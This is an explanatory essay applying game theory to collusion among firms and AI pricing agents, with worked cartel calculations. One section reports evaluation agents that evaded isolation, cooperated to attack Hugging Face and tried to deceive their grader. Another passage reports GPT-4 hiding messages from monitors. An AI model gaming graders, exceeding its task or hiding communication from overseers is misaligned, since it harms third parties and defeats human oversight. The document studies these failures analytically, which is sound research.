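Firms 1 and 2 do worse by merging. They cut their joint output from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price, but firm 3 responds by expanding from 1/4 to 1/3. Firm 3 now sells more at a higher price because of a merger it took no part in. Its profit is 1/16 without the merger and 1/9 with it, so no single value for firm 3 could cover both cases.

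The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid for the goods minus what they did pay, which equals half the square of total output. It falls at each step, from about 0.28 to 0.22 and then to 0.13. Between the first row and the last, buyers lose two and a half times as much as the firms gain. The game's payoffs don't include this loss because the buyers aren't players.

Each firm's decision to stay in the merger depends on what it expects the other two to do if it leaves. If it expects them to stay merged, it expects to earn 1/9 alone. Each firm would then need at least 1/9 to stay, but the three needs add up to 1/3 and only 1/4 is available, so the core is empty. If it expects them to separate, it expects to earn only 1/16 alone, and the equal division is in the core. Separation is more plausible if the remaining two can choose freely, because they would earn 1/16 each apart and 1/18 each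 together. A contract that bound them together would make leaving more attractive.

A characteristic function based on guaranteed minimums does not show any of this, because outsiders could always drive the price to zero by producing one whole unit. Every single firm and every pair would therefore have a value of zero, and every division of the 1/4 would be in the core. But outsiders who produced that much would also earn nothing, so a firm thinking of leaving has little reason to fear that they would.

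The merging pair's loss depends on the assumption that firms choose quantities. When firms sell slightly different products and choose prices, an outsider usually responds to a merger by raising its own price, so the merging firms normally gain too. Buyers lose whether firms choose quantities or prices.

### A cartel without a contract

Competition law forbids most agreements to keep prices high, so the members of a cartel usually cannot enforce their agreement in court. *Tacit collusion* is collusion without communication. The threat of retaliation makes it possible when play is repeated.

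If the three firms share the cartel's output equally, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/12 a round. A firm that cheats does best by producing 1/3, which brings it 1/9 in that round. If the other two then return to the separate equilibrium for good, the cheat earns 1/16 from then on. With a discount factor δ, keeping to the cartel is at least as good if

*1/12 ≥ (1 − δ)/9 + δ/16*,

which gives δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.53 for two firms and 0.75 for ten. More sellers make the cartel harder to sustain, which is good for buyers.

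A high price alone doesn't show that anyone is colluding in this way. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 by reacting to each other's prices. For example, if one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, prices rise by about 24% each time both update, and a $100 book reaches $24 million after about 58 rounds. Neither seller profits, because nobody buys the book at that price.

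Learning programs can also get stuck at a high price because they stopped trying low ones too early. An experimenter can test for this by forcing one program to undercut the other. If the rival cuts its own price in response and the first program ends up worse off, retaliation is keeping the price high. If the rival does nothing, undercutting would have been profitable, and the program had failed to learn that.

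### Programs that learn to price

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action. Each program received the previous round's prices and chose its next price from a fixed list. The programs trained against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds, with no way to communicate.

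With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the old level. With three or four sellers, the extra profit was smaller but didn't disappear. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

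Few firms could afford to let a program experiment with prices for that long. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions this objection and another, that competitors might exploit such programs. Language models avoid the first problem because they can start setting prices from written instructions.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first released in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in repeated markets without instructing them to collude. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected by how much. The evidence for retaliation came partly from the models' written reasoning, which mentioned wanting to avoid price wars. Like the private plans in the announcement games, this reasoning is weaker evidence than behaviour, such as a price war after one model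 is forced to cut its price.

Sellers can also collude by avoiding competition with each other. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of each of several products to sell. The firms remembered past rounds and, without communicating directly, divided the market, each concentrating on particular products. They coordinated on an outcome that suits sellers, but a divided market doesn't by itself show that a firm would punish a rival for entering its part of the market.

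In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in markets with two and three sellers. One model kept its prices above the equilibrium in both, so adding a third seller was not enough to restore competition with that model. But prices above equilibrium could come from a threat of retaliation or from a failure to find the best response, so this result does not establish retaliation.

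Evidence from real markets has a similar gap. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs adapted their strategies to collude.

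Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in two-station markets only where both stations had adopted a program. Weaker competition explains this better than improved demand forecasting, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. However, the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted a program, and margins don't show whether the programs retaliated.

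### Would collusion survive between different programs?

Many experiments have copies of the same program compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms, by contrast, use different models, algorithms and instructions, update them at different times and have different information. The agents in its pricing model can differ from one another. Each sees its own prices, sales and profits but doesn't know how demand works. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets where sellers use different language models.

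The three-firm cartel shows why differences between firms could matter. Suppose firm 3 has a discount factor of 0.5. An equal division, in which each firm produces 0.167, requires a discount factor of at least 0.57, so firm 3 would cheat. The other two could keep it in the cartel by letting it produce 0.178 and cutting their own output to 0.161 each, but they would then need discount factors of at least 0.62. Collusion is still possible, but the firms have to find an unequal division without discussing it, and the two more patient firms must accept less.

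Rival firms may also be more alike than they appear if they buy their pricing agents from the same few suppliers. The argument that different agents are unlikely to collude is therefore strongest when the agents have different information and goals, not just different brand names.

Buyers' own agents may be another weakness. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of buyers' language-model agents. The platform and sellers don't compete for the same sale, so neither is tempted to undercut the other.

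### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of those went on to join the attack.

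An unintended flaw in the evaluation gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to deceive the program they believed would grade them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that program worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Like the buyers in the market example, Hugging Face was harmed by cooperation among others. It's less clear that the agents resembled the firms, which have separate interests.

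Some of the cooperation would make sense even if each agent cared only about its own result, since sharing a discovery takes little effort and may attract help. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs and whose results only others could use. Some also passed on their notes as their runs were ending, when nobody could repay them. Selfish players in a volunteer's dilemma would each prefer to leave such work to somebody else. However, METR noticed no free-riding of this kind and only a few explicit trades.

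Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they had little to lose, and even slight concern for others could be enough to make them volunteer. Suppose an agent can give up a 5% chance of passing to raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each, which adds five expected passes among them. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1% of its own.

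Shared training could explain that concern. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to the internal model. Copies of a model tend to respond alike to the same message, so 700 agents joining an attack involves fewer independent decisions than 700 people each choosing to join. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. METR didn't investigate that question.

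The agents also faced the same obstacle. A general way of deceiving the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent could have used it without leaving less for the others. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour detected an interest in the grader in 97 and a wish to help other agents or gain from mutual help in 21. METR hadn't checked these classifications in detail.

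The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR warns that the agents made errors and may have described the behaviour too favourably.

On this evidence, the group looks more like a team with a shared aim than a coalition of rivals. Game theory still applies to a team, since its members have to coordinate. The agents developed ways to claim a job or object to a plan, and these sometimes failed. But the core and the Shapley value are of little use for analyzing players who all want the same result and have nothing to divide. An experimenter could separate the explanations by using a harmless task and letting only a few agents pass, so that helping one agent would reduce another's chances. If copies of one model still helped each other, their training would be a better explanation than a shared goal. Repeating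 the test with models from different companies would show how much the cooperation depended on the agents being alike.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. *Miscoordination* is failure to reach a shared goal. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals reach one outcome although another was possible that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. By this definition, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as conflict even if nobody is hostile. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. Its usual setting is a market, but Hammond and colleagues also include cooperation among agents whose shared goals harm others. The attack on Hugging Face fits this wider definition whether or not the participants had separate interests.

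Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The two agents shared the goal of letting the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect general improvements in AI to reduce such failures, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable.

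Giving all the drivers the same training would solve the emergency-vehicle problem, but in a market, similar training could help sellers settle on a common high price. Communication lets two robots agree on which side of a corridor to use, but it also lets two sellers agree on what to charge. People could monitor the messages agents send each other, but Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed a hidden message undetected 26% of the time. Newer models may be better at both hiding messages and finding them.

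Hiding information makes retaliation harder for everyone. If the three firms learn of a breach after two rounds instead of one, a firm that cheats earns 1/9 twice before the others respond, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the cartel rises from 0.57 to 0.76. In the four-player public goods game, with the fund doubled, the same delay raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to 0.58. A regulator could therefore weaken a cartel by delaying the publication of prices, but delaying the publication of fish catches would make it harder for fishermen to protect their stock.

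Other measures against collusion are more selective. Hammond and colleagues mention research in which requiring pricing programs to learn separately, or to choose from more widely spaced prices, obstructed collusion. Neither requirement would help warehouse robots that need to learn a common convention, but a rule for markets doesn't have to apply to them.

Contracts are harder to limit to cooperation that harms no one else. They sustained cooperation better than any other method Tewolde and colleagues tested, and they would also sustain the three-firm cartel. A firm gains at most 1/36 per round by cheating, so an enforceable penalty slightly above that would hold the cartel together even if the firms cared nothing about the future. Whoever enforces agents' contracts therefore needs to know who else the contracts affect. An agreement among fishing companies to catch less can prevent a tragedy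 of the commons, but it can also raise the price of fish now. Whether buyers eventually gain depends on how close the stock was to collapse.
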